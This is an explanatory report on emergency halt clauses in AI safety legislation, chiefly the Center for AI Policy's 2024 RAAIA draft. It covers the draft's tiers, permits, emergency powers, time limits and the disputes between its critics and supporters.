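# Emergency Halt Provisions in AI Safety Advocates' Model Legislation

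## What is an emergency halt provision, and which groups have drafted one?

An emergency halt provision is a clause in a law or draft law that lets a government order an AI developer to stop training or running a system immediately, leaving any dispute over the order until afterwards. Since 2024, several organisations that campaign on the dangers of advanced AI have drafted or outlined such clauses and offered them to legislators in Washington and London. None of the American texts had become law by early December 2026, and the British government had rejected the idea in September.

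Some of the clauses belong to model legislation, a complete draft law that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt in whole or part. It has no legal force. Groups write it because a busy legislator's office can do more with finished clauses than with a general appeal to act. The Center for AI Policy, in *Model Legislation* (2025), invited congressional offices to split off a small part of its draft or negotiate a compromise version, and did not insist on keeping its name attached. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* ("AIS" is AI safety), a later account of the group's work, argues that somebody has to bring good ideas for governing AI to the federal government because they do not spread on their own.

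### Emergency orders, permits and bans

An emergency halt order is a binding government order to stop or restrict an AI system immediately, without a hearing first. In public debate, people often confuse it with other ways governments can stop a company.

Under a permit system, a developer that has trained a model must get the regulator's approval before selling access to it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would work this way, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the regulator refuses, the model stays off the market, as it was before. The developer usually has to show that the model should be on sale.

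A regulator that comes to doubt a permit it has granted can notify the developer, hear evidence from both sides and then suspend the permit. The developer may end up unable to run its model, as it would under an emergency order, but the hearing comes before the suspension.

A standing ban applies to everyone building a class of AI system, even if nothing has gone wrong, and requires no finding about any particular model. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Van Beek (2025) set out the Future of Life Institute's request for a moratorium on developing AI systems that might escape human control, including systems able to improve or copy themselves. Van Beek also asked for a compulsory "off-switch" on all advanced AI systems. An off-switch is a piece of equipment, whereas British politicians and newspapers use the similar phrase "kill switch" for a legal power. A minister may hold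 that power but have no quick technical means of using it, or the equipment may exist without anyone in government being entitled to use it.

One law can combine several of these tools. An emergency power is still useful alongside a permit system, because a model can pass its tests and later turn out to be dangerous, and a developer can train a model without a permit.

### Five questions for the drafter

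Anyone who drafts an emergency clause has five questions to settle. The following clause is invented, and simpler than a real one would be:

> If the Director of the AI Office finds that a frontier model is likely to cause mass deaths within days, the Director may order its developer to stop training it, running it or sharing its weights. The order lapses after ten days unless a federal court extends it. The developer may challenge the order in that court at any time.

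1. **Who may order the stop?** Here it is one official. A drafter could choose a minister, the president or a committee instead. A single person can act fastest, and is also the easiest to lean on.

2. **On what trigger?** The trigger is the finding or event that must exist before anyone may issue the order. In the example it has three parts: the size of the harm (mass deaths), how sure the Director must be ("likely") and how soon the harm would come ("within days"). Replacing "is likely to" with "might" would widen the power enormously.

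3. **What may the official stop?** The example covers training, running and sharing weights. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines them in much the same way. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model. An order addressed to the developer therefore does nothing about a copy that a thief has already taken.

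4. **For how long?** A lapse is the automatic end of an order on a fixed date unless someone with authority extends it. The example allows ten days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes 72 hours in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). A lapse ends one order and leaves the power intact for next time. ARI's plan also has a sunset, under which the whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

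5. **Who reviews the order?** Here a federal court does. The drafter must also decide whether the court may grant a stay, which suspends the order while the challenge is going on. The example is silent about that, and the silence matters: if no stay is available, a ten-day order could run its full course before the judges reach a decision.

The answers depend on one another. If an order expires automatically, the government has to go to court to extend it. Otherwise, the company has to go to court to lift it, and bears the cost of the halt until the case is decided. A drafter who wants a loose trigger can make it more tolerable by having orders expire quickly, while a long order calls for a demanding trigger or quick review.

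The example also relies on the term "frontier model", which means one of the most capable AI models of its time. Capability is hard to reduce to one number, so drafters usually go by how much computing power a developer uses for training or how much money it spends. They measure computing power in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Both ARI and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, which ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach in about four months. ARI would cover only developers that have also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

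ARI concedes that computing power is a rough stand-in for danger, because better methods may let developers match today's frontier models with less of it. ARI wants the regulator to review the computing threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. In the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, the clause on updating the threshold provides only for increases. An emergency power limited to models above such a threshold would miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

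### The case for the power, and the worry about it

Advocates argue that harm from an AI system could spread faster than the government could hold a hearing or pass a law. A thief can copy stolen model weights as quickly as any other file, and an AI system can attack computer networks at software speed, while a hearing needs notice, evidence and a date. Ordinary regulation is even slower. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the first requirements for developers' safety plans, and would give developers at least a year to publish the plans. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, warned that events could overtake ordinary policymaking before its policies took effect. ARI likewise says that the safety standards in its own proposal, which the government would set on a regular cycle, might not anticipate a particular danger and might take too long to change.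 This is a good argument for enacting some emergency authority in advance, but a weaker one for letting an official act without a judge, since courts can hear urgent applications within hours.

The worry is that an official with the power to act first might use it wrongly, by misreading a test result or bowing to pressure from a competitor or a president. The company would then lose business, and its customers would lose a service they may depend on, before anyone had heard the other side. Winning in court later would not give the lost weeks back. Two recent American episodes lend the worry some weight, though neither involved an emergency statute. ARI complains that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes that in early August 2026 the administration reportedly completed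 a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models and declined to make it public. A developer cannot use criteria it has never seen to contest a decision. ARI still wants an emergency power, provided a statute spells out who may use it and when.

US constitutional law normally requires the government to give a company notice and a hearing before taking its property or stopping its business. Courts allow exceptions for urgent danger if a prompt hearing follows.

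### The texts, from 2024 to December 2026

The best known draft is the Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA). The group called itself a nonpartisan research organisation, but its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described its mission as directly convincing Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation. It published RAAIA, which remains a draft, on its website in March 2024 and formally announced it on 9 April. The announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists emergency powers among the key provisions, alongside a new federal agency, hardware monitoring and liability rules. Green-Lowe said in the announcement that the government must be ready to intervene rapidly in an AI emergency.

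The Center for AI Policy first put RAAIA online on 11 March 2024, the same day that Gladstone AI's Action Plan, by Harris and colleagues, came out. The center's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) describes the draft as corresponding to "Line of Effort 4" of that plan. The State Department had commissioned the plan from Gladstone, a four-person firm, in November 2022, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The firm spoke to more than two hundred people in governments, AI companies and safety organisations. The plan carries a notice that its conclusions do not reflect the department's views.

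Harris and colleagues grouped their recommendations into five lines of effort. The fourth, for Congress, looked four or more years ahead. It called for a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to license AI development, and for a system of criminal and civil liability. The executive summary places emergency powers under liability, proposing that the new regime could include "defining emergency powers to respond to dangerous and fast-moving AI-related incidents" that could do irreversible harm to national security. This partly defines a trigger, but the summary leaves the other four questions open.

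RAAIA would create an agency with almost the same name, and the bill also combines permits, liability and emergency powers. The Center itself used the word "corresponds," which does not show whether either text borrowed from the other. The Center added that it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion in Gladstone's 284 pages.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 the same year. It was an actual bill rather than model legislation, and AI safety groups were among its sponsors. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

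In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy published a rewritten model bill, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (RAIA). The Center admitted that the bill was "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, but described it as something like the minimum that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. The group closed before it could promote the bill. Green-Lowe had appealed to the public for donations, warning that without new money the Center would have to close within 30 days. In its last normal week, the staff finished an estimate of what RAIA would cost to implement, according to the Center's *AI Policy Weekly #77*. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* attributes the closure to lack of funding. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* admits to hiring mistakes and also blames funders who set the bar for advocacy too high and preferred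 to pay for research. RAIA and RAAIA, which the Center had offered to adapt for interested offices, are both still drafts.

The British texts date from 2026. ControlAI, which Computer Weekly describes as a group campaigning for stricter AI regulation, worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Sobel's amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, had eleven supporting sponsors, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs. The House of Commons had not considered it by 3 June. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed his own amendment, and TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he and Sobel were also pursuing new bills with ControlAI's backing. In September the government rejected the idea, as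 Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. On 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, another amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill appeared that would help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. The Democrat Lori Trahan was one of its original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces the act to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. ARI's blueprint, published in August, describes what a federal law should contain but does not include bill text, so it is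 not strictly model legislation.

Hashim and colleagues judged that there were three serious frontier AI bills by 4 December, none of which had passed. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte was not formally on the new version. Schiff had put forward the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft, the only one of the three with a Republican behind it. Under that draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect.

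## What could the government stop under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill?

The government could stop almost all work on frontier AI in the United States, at least for a time. RAAIA would let the head of a new federal agency halt the industry without anyone else's consent. If the President declared an emergency, the government could also seize model weights, occupy data centres and destroy equipment. Published accounts agree on most of these powers but conflict over how long the agency head alone could keep a halt in force.

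The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the bill section by section in *RTFB* (thezvi, 2024) after the Center announced it, and broadly supported it. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the bill in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, quoting passages on enforcement that Mowshowitz had left out. The Center's executive director, Green-Lowe (2024), disputed three of Chilson's claims in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, including one about the emergency powers.

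### The agency, the tiers and the permits

RAAIA would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an Administrator whom the President would appoint with Senate confirmation. Its senior officials could not own AI-related stock or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules would make it harder for an Administrator to profit from shutting down a favoured company's competitor, but they would not prevent pressure from the President who made the appointment.

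The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers of concern, which Mowshowitz sets out largely in the drafters' own words:

| Tier | Which systems belong in it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low concern | No capability likely to pose a major security risk. At first, anything trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing |
| 2, medium concern | A small chance of acquiring such a capability. At first, anything trained with 10²⁴ FLOP or more that does not belong in a higher tier | Register the training plan in advance and test the model every month |
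| 3, high concern | At least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits and take safety measures |
| 4, extremely high concern | The agency would write the definition within 12 months | The agency would write the deployment requirements within 30 months |

RAAIA's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundredth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint. A cluster of chips that needed four months to reach that higher figure would pass RAAIA's threshold in a little over a day. Tier 2 would therefore include many systems well behind the frontier, although their developers would mostly just have to submit paperwork and test results to the agency.

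Two of the tiers could stop work without an emergency. If a Tier 2 model scored 80% on any of the benchmarks listed in the bill, its developer would have to report the result and stop training, even if no official had found a problem, because the model would now be in Tier 3 and need a permit. Tier 4 might work much like a standing ban. When writing the Tier 4 requirements, the agency would consider whether developers had mathematical proof that a system was "robustly aligned", and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to copy itself. Mowshowitz thinks nobody can currently offer such assurances about a system powerful enough for that tier.

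In Tier 3, a developer would need separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. A hardware permit would cover one particular collection of machines. A training permit would cover one system, with the features the developer had declared in advance. A weights permit would let the developer possess a single set of weights, and a deployment permit would let it offer the final version of a model to a specified group of users. The developer would have to apply again after any substantial change.

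Panels of three human "AI judges" would rule on applications within 60 days. The Administrator would appoint the judges, and the agency would assign them to cases at random. Developers of narrower tools, such as fraud detection or weather forecasting, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. A grandfather clause would protect existing systems.

### Who could act, and on what finding

An emergency under RAAIA would have two stages. In the first, according to Chilson, the Administrator could shut down the entire frontier AI industry "on his own authority". Green-Lowe disputed how long that power would last, but not its existence or its reach across the whole industry. The second stage would begin when the President declared an AI emergency.

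Mowshowitz describes only the presidential stage and lists all the emergency measures under it: suspending permits, stopping frontier AI work, requiring precautions, seizing weights, limiting access to hardware, imposing a general moratorium and taking other necessary steps. Chilson also says seizures would begin only after the President's declaration. This limit is sensible because a company can restart a paused training run but cannot easily recover from losing its machines. The accounts are less clear about when the milder measures could begin, but it would be odd if an official who could shut down an industry could not order one company to tighten its security.

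Mowshowitz describes the ground for a presidential declaration as a national security risk related to AI. The passage he quotes from the emergency clause refers more specifically to "an imminent major security risk".

Other parts of the bill suggest what the drafters meant by a major security risk. The definition of Tier 2 lists bioweapons, cyberattacks and fully autonomous artificial agents as examples of threats that a system might accelerate. When reviewing an application to deploy a model, the agency would also consider whether the system could advance AI capabilities on its own, or survive, replicate and spread without human help. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice or a hiring tool that discriminated would be very different from these examples, even if it harmed many people.

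The requirement that a major security risk be "imminent" does much to limit the government's emergency power. Every Tier 3 system either has a capability that could pose a major security risk or is close enough to the frontier that nobody fully understands the threat. Without the requirement, the government could declare an emergency over any leading company's main product on an ordinary day.

An imminent risk is easier to show than imminent harm. If a company were a week away from finishing a model that could help amateurs make a pathogen, the risk would exist in a week, but an outbreak might be a year off or might never come. A cautious Administrator could call that risk imminent, while a clause that required imminent harm would probably not cover the case.

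The trigger also leaves much to the judgment of one official. The quoted passage covers actions that "the Administrator deems necessary", and courts usually give an official more discretion under that wording than under "are necessary". A judge would probably ask whether the Administrator had reasonable grounds for the belief, and would be less likely to ask whether it was correct. The passage names the Administrator, although Mowshowitz describes the powers as the President's. Chilson's account, in which the President declares the emergency and the Administrator then decides what to do about it, fits the wording better.

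### From added precautions to a general moratorium

The mildest measure is an order to take precautions, which would leave the model running under new conditions. The bill's examples of what the agency might require for ordinary permits are outside audits, penetration testing (in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems), limits on computing use, and watermarks. An emergency order could presumably impose any of these immediately.

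The government could stop one activity at one company by suspending one of four kinds of permit. For example, a company might be selling one model while training its successor. If the model on sale proved dangerous, the government could suspend the deployment permit, and users would lose access while training continued. If the successor were the dangerous one, the government could suspend the training permit without cutting off existing customers. Suspending a weights permit would be harsher, because the company could no longer lawfully keep a model it had paid to train. Suspending a hardware permit might force a whole cluster of machines to stand idle, even if it was also doing other work.

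Some developers would have no permit for the government to suspend. Tier 2 systems would not need one, systems that predate the law would be grandfathered, and a reckless developer might not apply. In these cases, the government would need the broader power to stop actions related to frontier AI, which does not depend on a permit. How far down the tiers that power would reach depends on the definition of "frontier AI system", which the Center for AI Policy listed among the bill's key provisions.

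Some developers would already have a shutdown plan when an emergency order arrived. According to Mowshowitz, the agency would score applicants for training permits on their plans for handling unexpected results, including by halting training completely and telling the government. It would score applicants for deployment permits on their plans to monitor the system and shut it down if needed. For these developers, an emergency order would often in effect mean carrying out a plan the agency had already read, though a developer without permits might have no plan.

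A stop order would leave the weights on the developer's drives, where an employee or a thief could start the model again. Seizing the weights would prevent this, but only for the copies that officials could find. In a passage on open-source models, the bill refers to the risk that such a system "might be difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if it later proved dangerous. Emergency orders can't contain weights that a developer has already published, so the bill's main protection in that case is the permit the developer would have needed beforehand. Seizure would also give the government a working copy of a dangerous model, which it would have to guard.

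Limiting access to hardware would work even if officials did not know which model was dangerous. A developer that loses access to its chips cannot train a large model or serve it to millions of users. RAAIA would also set up a registry of high-performance AI hardware, so the government would know where many of the chips were. Chilson notes that it would be a crime to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even one covered chip without the required form.

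Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, argued that officials would have trouble cutting off the hardware if developers spread training across many scattered machines. Recent research by Google suggested that developers might be able to train a frontier model this way, without gathering specialised chips in one place. Mowshowitz agreed that this could become a serious problem but expected the approach to remain inefficient, and hard to scale up to truly dangerous models, for some time.

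A general moratorium would apply to everyone at once, including companies whose models had given no cause for alarm. That would be hard on those companies, but a moratorium would make sense in some emergencies. For instance, if a method for turning safe models into dangerous ones leaked online, the problem would affect all developers, so an order to just one would achieve little.

The last item on the list allows "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the Administrator considers necessary. Consistency with the statutory scheme is a real but loose limit. The bill's stated primary purpose is to reduce major security risks from frontier AI systems, so an Administrator could hardly use this power to settle a copyright dispute. But the bill also says that the Act "shall be interpreted broadly", and a court that followed that instruction would allow many kinds of action.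 Cutting a data centre's internet connection would probably qualify, and ordering a cloud company to drop a customer might too.

### Guards, marshals and the destruction of equipment

Most companies would probably obey a written order, but the bill would allow force against those that did not. After a presidential declaration, according to Chilson, the Administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software. Guards could enforce this by "physically removing any unauthorized persons from specified facilities" and "taking full possession and control of specified locations or equipment". The Administrator could call on the FBI and the US Marshals, and direct other federal law enforcement officers. Green-Lowe's letter did not challenge any of this.

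Advocates of such a power would point to a company that refuses to comply, or to a system that its developer can no longer control. In either case, writing to the chief executive would accomplish nothing, and someone would have to go to the site. A new agency would probably not have its own trained force in its first years, which may explain why the bill lets it borrow one.

When any other order ends, the company can turn its machines back on or ask for its property back, but officials cannot restore a chip they have crushed or a set of weights whose only copy they have erased. If the Administrator had misread a test result, the mistake would be permanent. Destroying software has a clear use, because deleting every copy of a set of weights is the only sure way to stop anyone from running the model. The case for destroying hardware is weaker, because guards who control a building can cut the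 power, and the chips inside are general-purpose machines that would be harmless if someone else had them.

The agency would have strong investigative powers even without an emergency. Chilson lists subpoenas, compelled testimony, raids and demands for any evidence the agency considered relevant, including in "proactive" investigations begun before anyone suspected a particular offence. An emergency order would often follow such an investigation, because the agency would have to learn about a dangerous model before it could stop it.

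### How long a halt could last

Chilson says the Administrator could use the emergency powers alone for six months. Green-Lowe replied that Chilson had overstated the duration, and that the powers "would lapse after 2 months without presidential approval". Mowshowitz says the President could declare an emergency for up to a year, and anything longer would require Congress.

Mowshowitz's one-year figure is compatible with either of the others, since it concerns the presidential stage. The two-month and six-month figures conflict, but both may have a basis in the bill. The clause might allow an order to run for six months in total but end it after two unless the President approved. In that case, Chilson reported the maximum and overlooked the condition.

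Another possibility is that they read different drafts. The Center for AI Policy had put the bill online four weeks before announcing it. The bill's section on rulemaking mentions the emergency powers "granted by Section 11", but in the version that Mowshowitz read, section 11 deals with permit appeals and the emergency powers are in section 16. The drafters evidently moved the clause and forgot to update the reference, but that does not show that they also changed the number of months.

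Neither Chilson nor Green-Lowe quoted the bill's time limit, though Chilson quoted other parts of the bill word for word. Two months is more likely, because Green-Lowe ran the organisation that wrote the bill and was in a better position to know what it provided. But he was also defending the bill in public, and the conflict is unresolved.

The difference between a two-month and a six-month limit affects accountability as well as cost. Under the shorter limit, the President would soon have to take responsibility for the halt or let it end, whereas the longer one would let an appointee keep an industry closed for six months before the President had to do either. The form of the President's approval also matters, because the one-year clock would start immediately if approval meant declaring an emergency. If the President only had to sign the Administrator's order, the halt might continue for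 a while before the clock started.

According to Mowshowitz, an AI emergency under RAAIA could not last more than a year unless Congress extended it. This is stricter than the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the general American law on the subject, which lets the President renew an emergency every year. Presidents have kept some emergencies going for decades under that law.

The agency's ordinary powers would continue after the emergency, however. Developers would still need permits when a halt expired, and the Administrator could have tightened the criteria in the meantime, so a company that regained its legal right to apply for a training permit might still not get one. The bill would also let a new rule skip the usual 60-day wait if the Administrator determined that this was necessary to contain a major security risk.

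### Challenging an order, or defying it

As Mowshowitz describes the bill, a company that lost a permit case before the three-judge panel could go to an appeals board, which could consider the whole case afresh, and then to the federal courts. Neither he nor Chilson says whether a company could use this route against an emergency order, or how quickly a court would have to hear such a case.

Chilson says the bill would constrain the standard of judicial review and shorten the time for appeals, but he does not tie either point to emergency orders. The one standard of review Mowshowitz quotes applies to new rules that make definitions or scoring criteria stricter, not to orders to stop.

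General law applies to questions a statute doesn't address. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by a final federal agency order challenge it in court, and a judge can stay the order while the case continues. Courts do not treat the President as an agency under that law, so a company might find it easier to challenge an order from the Administrator than a declaration from the President. The company would also be asking a judge to overrule the government on a matter of national security when the government holds much of the technical evidence, and judges tend to be reluctant to do that.

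The bill would also give a second agency official, the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, legal standing to contest the Administrator's decisions as not cautious enough. In comments that Mowshowitz published, Robins welcomed this arrangement but worried that confidentiality rules might hinder the deputy. If this arrangement extended to emergencies, the Administrator could face a legal challenge from the company for ordering a halt or from the deputy for hesitating to order one.

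According to Mowshowitz, anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps within their power to comply would commit a felony, with a sentence of 10 to 25 years in prison. People who could not do what the order required would be protected. For example, a developer could not recall weights it had published a year earlier, so failing to do so would not be a crime. But an executive who let a training run continue because it was nearly finished could be prosecuted.

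The same range of sentences would apply to training a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit, or lying in an application. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be only a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in prison. An emergency order would therefore raise the sentence facing a developer that had never applied, if it carried on with its work, from at most a year to at least ten years.

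With penalties like these, hardly any company would ignore an order in the hope that a court would later strike it down. It would have to stop first and then sue, and whether it could resume work before the court ruled would depend largely on getting a stay.

Chilson reports that the government could also prosecute agency employees for "willfully and intentionally" refusing to perform their duties under the Act. This could presumably include an official who refused to carry out a halt they thought unjustified. The provision would make it harder for a sympathetic official to protect a company, but it would also remove an informal check on bad orders.

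### A halt from day 0 to the vote in Congress

Suppose the Administrator decides that several companies are about to finish models that pose an imminent major security risk, and wants to stop all frontier training for as long as the bill allows. If the President's year begins only when the Administrator's time runs out, the halt would go roughly as follows.

- **Day 0:** The Administrator orders the companies to stop, without a hearing. From this point, anyone who ignores the order and could have complied risks 10 to 25 years in prison. The companies can ask a federal court to intervene, but must stop work in the meantime unless they obtain a stay.
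- **Day 1 to about day 60:** The halt continues on the Administrator's authority alone. The President may declare an emergency at any time, and the Administrator could then seize weights and equipment and send federal officers to take over data centres. A declaration on day 1 would bring the deadline for Congress forward to about day 366.
- **About day 60:** By Green-Lowe's account, the order lapses unless the President approves it. By Chilson's, it can continue until about day 180 without the President.
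- **The day the Administrator's time runs out:** The President declares an emergency, and the one-year limit begins to run.
- **About day 425, or about day 545 if Chilson is right:** The emergency ends and the companies may resume work under their ordinary permits, unless Congress has voted to extend it.

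## What did critics object to in that bill, and what did its authors answer or change?

Libertarian critics thought RAAIA gave officials far too much power, while some people who feared AI thought it might not be enough. Green-Lowe answered a few of these objections for the Center for AI Policy. Mowshowitz, an outside supporter, addressed more of them and conceded several. In April 2025 the Center published a rewritten bill with a much narrower scope, but it did not cite the criticism as its reason.

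### "Dictatorial" powers

Chilson called the emergency powers of the President and the Administrator "dictatorial", although by his own account the Administrator could order only the six-month shutdown without the President. Seizures and guards would first require a presidential declaration.

Green-Lowe, who put the limit at two months, called it "a reasonable precaution for true AI emergencies". That answers the complaint about length but not the main complaint, that one appointee could close an industry at all. Green-Lowe did not explain why one person should have that power, whether for two months or six.

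Dictator is a poor description, though, because a dictator answers to nobody, and under the bill only Congress could extend an AI emergency beyond a year. Chilson omits this limit and wrongly calls the emergency powers "unchecked" at the end of his article. His objection is stronger for the first weeks of a halt. If the Administrator refused to back down, only a judge who granted a stay or a President who overruled or dismissed the Administrator could end the halt quickly.

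The two men also disagreed about which systems the bill would regulate, which affects the emergency powers because they would apply only to "frontier AI". Chilson wrote that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe answered that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. According to Mowshowitz, the bill lists weather forecasting among the uses that qualify for a short fast-track form. A developer who must file even a short form is not exempt in the ordinary sense, so Green-Lowe overstated his case, as Chilson did by leaving out the fast track.

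On open-source projects, Chilson claimed that developers would have to verify and track all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe replied that these projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules to them fairly, but neither point is about tracking. According to Mowshowitz, knowing customers' identities and having a plan for tracing the model are factors in the agency's scoring, and the agency could not reject an open-source system automatically. But he also concluded that a high-concern model with published weights would fail five of the eight deployment factors, a result he approved of. For the model's developer, such a low score would have much the same effect as an automatic rejection.

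### Prior restraint

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government order that prevents publication rather than punishing it afterwards, and American courts presume such orders unconstitutional.

Duffield gave no argument for this claim, at least in the one-sentence post that Mowshowitz quotes, and Mowshowitz's reply contained no legal argument either. He accused libertarian critics of raising false alarms about every bill. He wanted critics who could distinguish a bill that would clearly fail in court from one that was merely doubtful, and who would ideally give probabilities.

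One could argue for Duffield's view by treating software as a form of expression. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the government could not make a mathematician get a licence before publishing encryption source code, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. By the same reasoning, a permit to release model weights looks like a licence to publish. The argument is weaker for weights than for source code, since nobody reads weights to find out what the author thinks. It is weaker still against an order to stop training, because the developer has not yet tried to publish anything.

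Courts have also occasionally accepted a prior restraint when the danger seemed grave enough. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. If the government halted the release of a model that could help amateurs make a pathogen, its lawyers would surely cite that case. Duffield's objection is therefore stronger against RAAIA's routine permits than against its emergency clause.

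The Cato Institute (2026) later made a related objection to government approval of AI models. It argued that an AI counterpart to the Food and Drug Administration would probably punish companies that were out of political favour, and that the risk of retaliation would be especially high because people can use AI to create expressive content.

RAAIA is open to this criticism because the agency would score applicants partly on their "reputation" and on their willingness to carry out their safety plans. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, saw that this could lead officials to deny Elon Musk a permit or lock out newcomers. American courts are particularly strict about licences for speech when officials have that much freedom to favour some applicants over others.

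### Getting round Congress and the courts

Chilson posted part of the bill's rulemaking section on social media, complaining that six paragraphs were an attempt "to route around any potential checks from Congress or the courts". In Reason, he added that the agency would be funded by its own fees and fines, giving it a reason to levy them and weakening Congress's control over its budget. Mowshowitz had skipped the rulemaking section on his first reading and left it to Gemini, Google's chatbot, but went back to it after Chilson's post.

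Two of the disputed clauses concern the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before the rules take effect. As the Heritage Foundation (2024) explains, Congress can then vote on a resolution of disapproval without the usual Senate delays, including the filibuster. If the President signs the resolution, or Congress overrides a veto, the rule is void and the agency may not adopt a "substantially similar" one unless Congress passes a new law.

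Congress used this procedure 16 times in 2017, three times in 2021 and 22 times in 2025, according to a Harvard Law School paper, *Congressional Review Act* (2026). The check Chilson wanted to protect has become more important since he wrote.

RAAIA would let the Administrator, an appointee, waive the usual 60-day wait for a rule needed to contain a major security risk. The Congressional Review Act already allows similar waivers, but it gives the decision to the President, on grounds such as national security or an imminent threat to health or safety.

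Congress could still reject the rule afterwards, because the clause expressly preserves the disapproval procedure. Chilson's statement that the bill attempts to "exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act" is therefore too strong. Mowshowitz thought the clause reasonable, partly because he believed a court could review the Administrator's finding of a major security risk. That is doubtful because the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing determinations under it, although judges disagree about how far the bar extends. A company could still sue over the rule itself.

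Under RAAIA, a new rule that changed "at least one material threshold or material consequence" by 20% or more would not count as substantially the same as one that Congress had rejected. The drafters reasoned that AI changes quickly, so two rules may look alike and still differ in substance.

If Congress rejected a rule requiring a permit for any system trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, the Administrator could reissue it with a threshold of 1.2 × 10²⁵, and it would legally be a different rule. The Administrator could also make the rule stricter by lowering the threshold to 0.8 × 10²⁵. Under the urgent-rule clause, the new version could take effect immediately. Congress would have to start again, and the President could veto its second attempt.

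Mowshowitz conceded that Chilson had "a strong point" here, called the arrangement "clearly shenanigans", and wanted the drafters to remove it. He suggested requiring agencies to label any rule that might resemble a rejected one, so that Congress could either send it back or change its mind. The clause also cites the wrong paragraph of the Congressional Review Act for the ban on reissuing rules, an error similar to the mistaken reference to section 11.

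A court reviewing a new rule ordinarily asks whether the agency stayed within its authority and gave sensible reasons. Under RAAIA, a court could weaken or set aside a rule that made a definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI stricter only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the Administrator had exceeded the office's authority. That standard requires much stronger proof than the "more likely than not" standard used in most civil cases.

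A company relying on the first ground would have to prove a negative about systems that, by the bill's definition, may pose threats nobody fully understands, so a badly reasoned rule could survive because nobody could prove it unnecessary. Mowshowitz at first thought a judge would laugh at the clause. He did not like it, but thought it narrow enough to tolerate.

Chilson called the bill a one-way ratchet because the Administrator could update the rules but would find it difficult to "weaken or loosen" them. Mowshowitz noticed a similar asymmetry in the yearly review of thresholds, which would require the Administrator to fix thresholds that were inadequate but not to relax ones that had become unnecessary. People who fear a catastrophe much more than a delay have a reason to write a law this way, but if the agency's early rules were too strict, they would tend to stay that way.

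None of these three clauses applies directly to an order for a particular company to stop, because American administrative law distinguishes rules, which set policy, from orders, which decide cases. A moratorium on the whole industry is harder to classify because it closely resembles a rule. The drafters seem to have anticipated the problem, since the bill provides that nothing in the rulemaking section limits the emergency powers.

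The clauses could still widen an emergency halt indirectly. If a worrying system fell just outside the definition of frontier AI, the Administrator could broaden the definition to cover it by urgent rule, then issue the emergency order as soon as the rule took effect. The developer could challenge the order in the usual way, but would need clear and convincing evidence to overturn the definition.

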